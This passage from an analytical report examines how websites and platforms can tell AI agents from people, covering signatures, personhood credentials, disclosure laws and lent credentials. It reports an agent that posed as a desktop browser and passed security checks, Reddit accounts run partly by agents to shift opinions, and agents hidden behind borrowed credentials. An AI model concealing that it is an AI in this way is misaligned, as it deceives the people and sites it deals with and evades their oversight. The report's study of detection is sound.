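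World has paid people in its own cryptocurrency for agreeing to a scan. Adler and colleagues warn in general terms that such tokens can create complex financial relationships between issuers and holders. Altman leads a company that sells autonomous agents and chairs another that sells a way to distinguish people from agents. These financial incentives are reasons to want outside audits, though they don't show that the technology is faulty.

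### Signed requests and agent IDs

Agents can also identify themselves. Automated visitors have long been able to give their name in the "user agent" line of each request to a website, but this line is ordinary text, so anyone can write any name in it.

Web Bot Auth is an emerging standard that identifies agents by a digital signature instead of a name. A company that runs agents creates two linked numbers, a private key it keeps secret and a public key it publishes. Its software uses the private key to sign part of each request. The website uses the public key to check the signature, which nobody can feasibly produce without the private key. The website can then let the company's agents in, limit how often they visit, or refuse them.

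A valid signature shows whose key signed the request. If the key belongs to a company that runs agents for millions of customers, the signature doesn't show which customer's agent sent the request or whether that customer approved what the agent is doing. Signing is voluntary, so an unsigned request shows even less. In the FP-Agent study, Wang and colleagues point out that malicious operators can decline to identify themselves and that honest ones may not identify themselves consistently.

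Other proposals would connect an agent to the person behind it. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could show a website proof that its owner holds a personhood credential. The proof would not reveal the owner's name, but the website could use it to suspend the owner if the agent misbehaved and to recognise when several agents belonged to one person. An auction site could use this to stop a seller from using ten agents to bid up the price of their own goods.

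World released a tool of this kind, AgentKit, in March 2026. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, it lets verified people delegate their World ID to agents cryptographically. Quartz reports that one person can register many agents, each of which can prove that a real, unique person is behind it. In a demonstration described by Unchained, agents bought 500 hats from an online shop that allowed one per verified human, no matter how many agents that person had registered. The shop only needed to limit how many hats each person got, so it didn't have to distinguish agents from people.

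An anonymous link to an owner isn't always enough. Someone defrauded by an agent may want to sue its owner, and Adler and colleagues note that this requires knowing who the owner is. They expect that a fuller framework for verifying agents and their owners will be necessary. An agent ID could work like a car's number plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets an authority look up the registered keeper. Such a system would raise the same questions about power as personhood credentials, since somebody would have to keep the register and decide who may consult it.

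Website owners and agent companies also disagree about who should control identification. An article about a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity in the JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, discusses whether agents should identify themselves through each platform's own system or through a credential that works everywhere. Amazon also blocked Muse soon after its launch, according to EconoTimes. If large websites turn away agents that identify themselves, operators have less reason to adopt any of these systems, as the agent Tenner complained to Schneier.

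### Bots posing as agents and an agent posing as a browser

Two cases from the autumn of 2026 show how unreliable unsigned names can be. Both come from the security company Cequence, and *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported them in November.

An online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one October week from software using the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and failed. The visitors were really bots trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk.

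That was about one and a half times the number of visits Cequence counted from all genuine agents across five industries that week, which implies roughly 276,000 genuine visits. Even if all of those had gone to this marketplace under the same name, 60 per cent of the visits under that name would have been false. The actual share must have been much higher.

The second case was the reverse. A day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, a large telephone company began seeing new automated traffic on its websites. Within three weeks, that traffic rose from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The software signed in, passed the extra security checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping baskets, while identifying itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

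A browser update revealed the automated traffic. The company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but adoption in this traffic rose from almost none to about 98 per cent in 48 hours, which suggests that one operator was updating a large set of browsers in the cloud. The company could see this pattern only by comparing thousands of visits, because a single visitor who updates on the first day is unremarkable. Cequence's scoring classed more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

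Pogorelec doesn't name the agent, and its identification seems to be based on the launch date and the traffic's behaviour. There is strong evidence that the traffic was automated, but weaker evidence that it came from that particular product.

Signed requests would have helped in the first case, because the bots could not have produced a valid signature. They would have helped in the second only if the agent's operator had chosen to sign. The marketplace could also have recognised the threat without knowing what the visitors were, since software that visits only the sign-in page and always fails to sign in is a threat whether or not it is an AI agent.

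Cequence sells software that detects agents by their behaviour, so it profits if customers stop trusting the names agents give. Its advice to judge sessions by behaviour and ignore those names describes its own product. It has also overstated its case before. Cequence (2026) argued in a June blog post against rival methods that rely on code in the visitor's browser, claiming that "AI agents do not run browsers". All seven agents in the FP-Agent study ran browsers, and so did the agent in Cequence's own later example. The marketplace and telephone figures may well be accurate, but Cequence chose which cases to publish.

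Other companies in the same business report similar problems. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a survey from Fingerprint, which sells tools for identifying devices. Of 300 leaders in American financial services, 79 per cent said they had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers. A firm that had noticed a single impostor counts towards that figure, so it doesn't measure how much traffic is false. While 95 per cent were confident they could tell real assistants from impostors, only 45 per cent reported detecting and stopping impostors as they arrived.

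### What disclosure laws require

Some laws require disclosure that an AI is involved, but they cover only part of what agents do.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies from 2 August 2026 under the text adopted in 2024. Its main rule for conversations covers providers, meaning the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own names. They must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A developer could comply by building in a notice, but the rule doesn't cover someone who only uses an agent.

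A separate rule in Article 50 binds deployers, who use AI systems for more than personal purposes. They must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time only for another Article 50 duty, which is to mark AI-generated output so that software can recognise it.

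California passed its bot law in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. As enacted, the law forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law applies to the person who uses the bot and places no duty on the platforms where bots operate.

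That leaves out much of what autonomous agents do. An agent that answers a bookkeeper's question is neither selling anything nor seeking a vote. The law would also not have covered most of the Zurich accounts' attempts to change people's opinions on Reddit. It defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the actions are not the result of a person. If an owner writes most of an account's messages and an agent writes the rest, the account may not count as a bot.

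Neither law requires an agent to reveal who operates it, and Adler and colleagues note the same of bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023. Disclosure laws also affect only people who obey them or can be caught, and an authority has to detect an undisclosed agent before it can punish the failure to disclose. These laws could still make a large difference to honest use. If the main developers built in a notice by default, recipients would no longer have to guess about a delegated agent whose owner had not thought to mention it.

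### Lent credentials

Like a test at sign-up, a personhood credential shows that an account belongs to a person, but not that the person is the one using it. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who verifies a dating profile and then lets an agent write all the messages. They add that a dating site that forbids this may have to rely on signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours.

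Repeated checks don't fully solve this. They can expose a stolen or sold credential, because the original holder is no longer there to confirm it. But the owner of a delegated agent can pass each check and then hand the account back to the agent.

People may also rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a website lets one credential verify many accounts, like the existing businesses that pay workers a fraction of a cent for each CAPTCHA they solve for bots. Limiting each credential to one account per website makes this more expensive, because a worker who can solve a thousand CAPTCHAs a day can verify only one account on each site. The limit doesn't stop an operator who needs only one account, since they can use their own credential or borrow someone else's.

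Lending isn't always abuse, and AgentKit is built for it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that people who need to delegate will find a way around an outright ban. It recommends stating a policy, asking people to justify exceptions and recording them. This would give an observer better information about honest users, but someone hiding an agent has no reason to cooperate.

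A credential may be no evidence of whether a person wrote a particular message. If people who use delegated agents hold credentials as often as everyone else, seeing a credential has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### What a missing credential means

Adler and colleagues suggest that unverified agents might come to look suspicious, because agents with trustworthy owners would have a strong incentive to get verified. This relies on a result from economics that people who can prove good news will reveal it, so others learn to distrust those who stay silent. It works only if proof is easy to provide, and most honest people and agents currently have no credentials to show.

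A missing credential is stronger evidence that an account is run by an agent when more people hold credentials. The table shows this for the imagined platform, which has 1,000 agents among 10 million accounts. The middle columns give the results if none of these agents has a credential, and the last column gives them if half use a borrowed one.

| People who hold a credential | People without one | Likelihood ratio of a missing credential | Chance that an account without one is an agent | Likelihood ratio if half the agents borrow one |
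|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,499,050 | 1.05 | 1 in 9,500 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 4,999,500 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
| 95% | 499,950 | 20 | 1 in 501 | 10 |

If 5 per cent of human users have a credential and no agent borrows one, an agent is only 100/95, or about 1.05, times as likely as a human to lack a credential, so a missing credential is almost no evidence that a user is an agent. At 95 per cent adoption, this likelihood ratio rises to 100/5, or 20.

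If agents borrow people's credentials, having a credential can become evidence that an account is an agent. Suppose 5 per cent of people hold credentials but half of agents use borrowed ones. Finding a credential then multiplies the odds that an account is an agent by ten, while finding none lowers them. This could happen if operators get credentials because websites demand them from agents, while most people don't bother.

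Even if 95 per cent of people adopt the credential, its absence provides only 3.0 of the 11.4 natural-log units of evidence that the observer needs. Its absence would be enough on its own only if no more than about one person in 90,000 lacked the credential.

The 5 per cent of people still without a credential would not be a random selection, and would probably include refugees, people whose governments had refused them a credential, and people who objected to having their eyes scanned. Closing every account without a credential would remove 1,000 agents and about 500,000 people from the platform.
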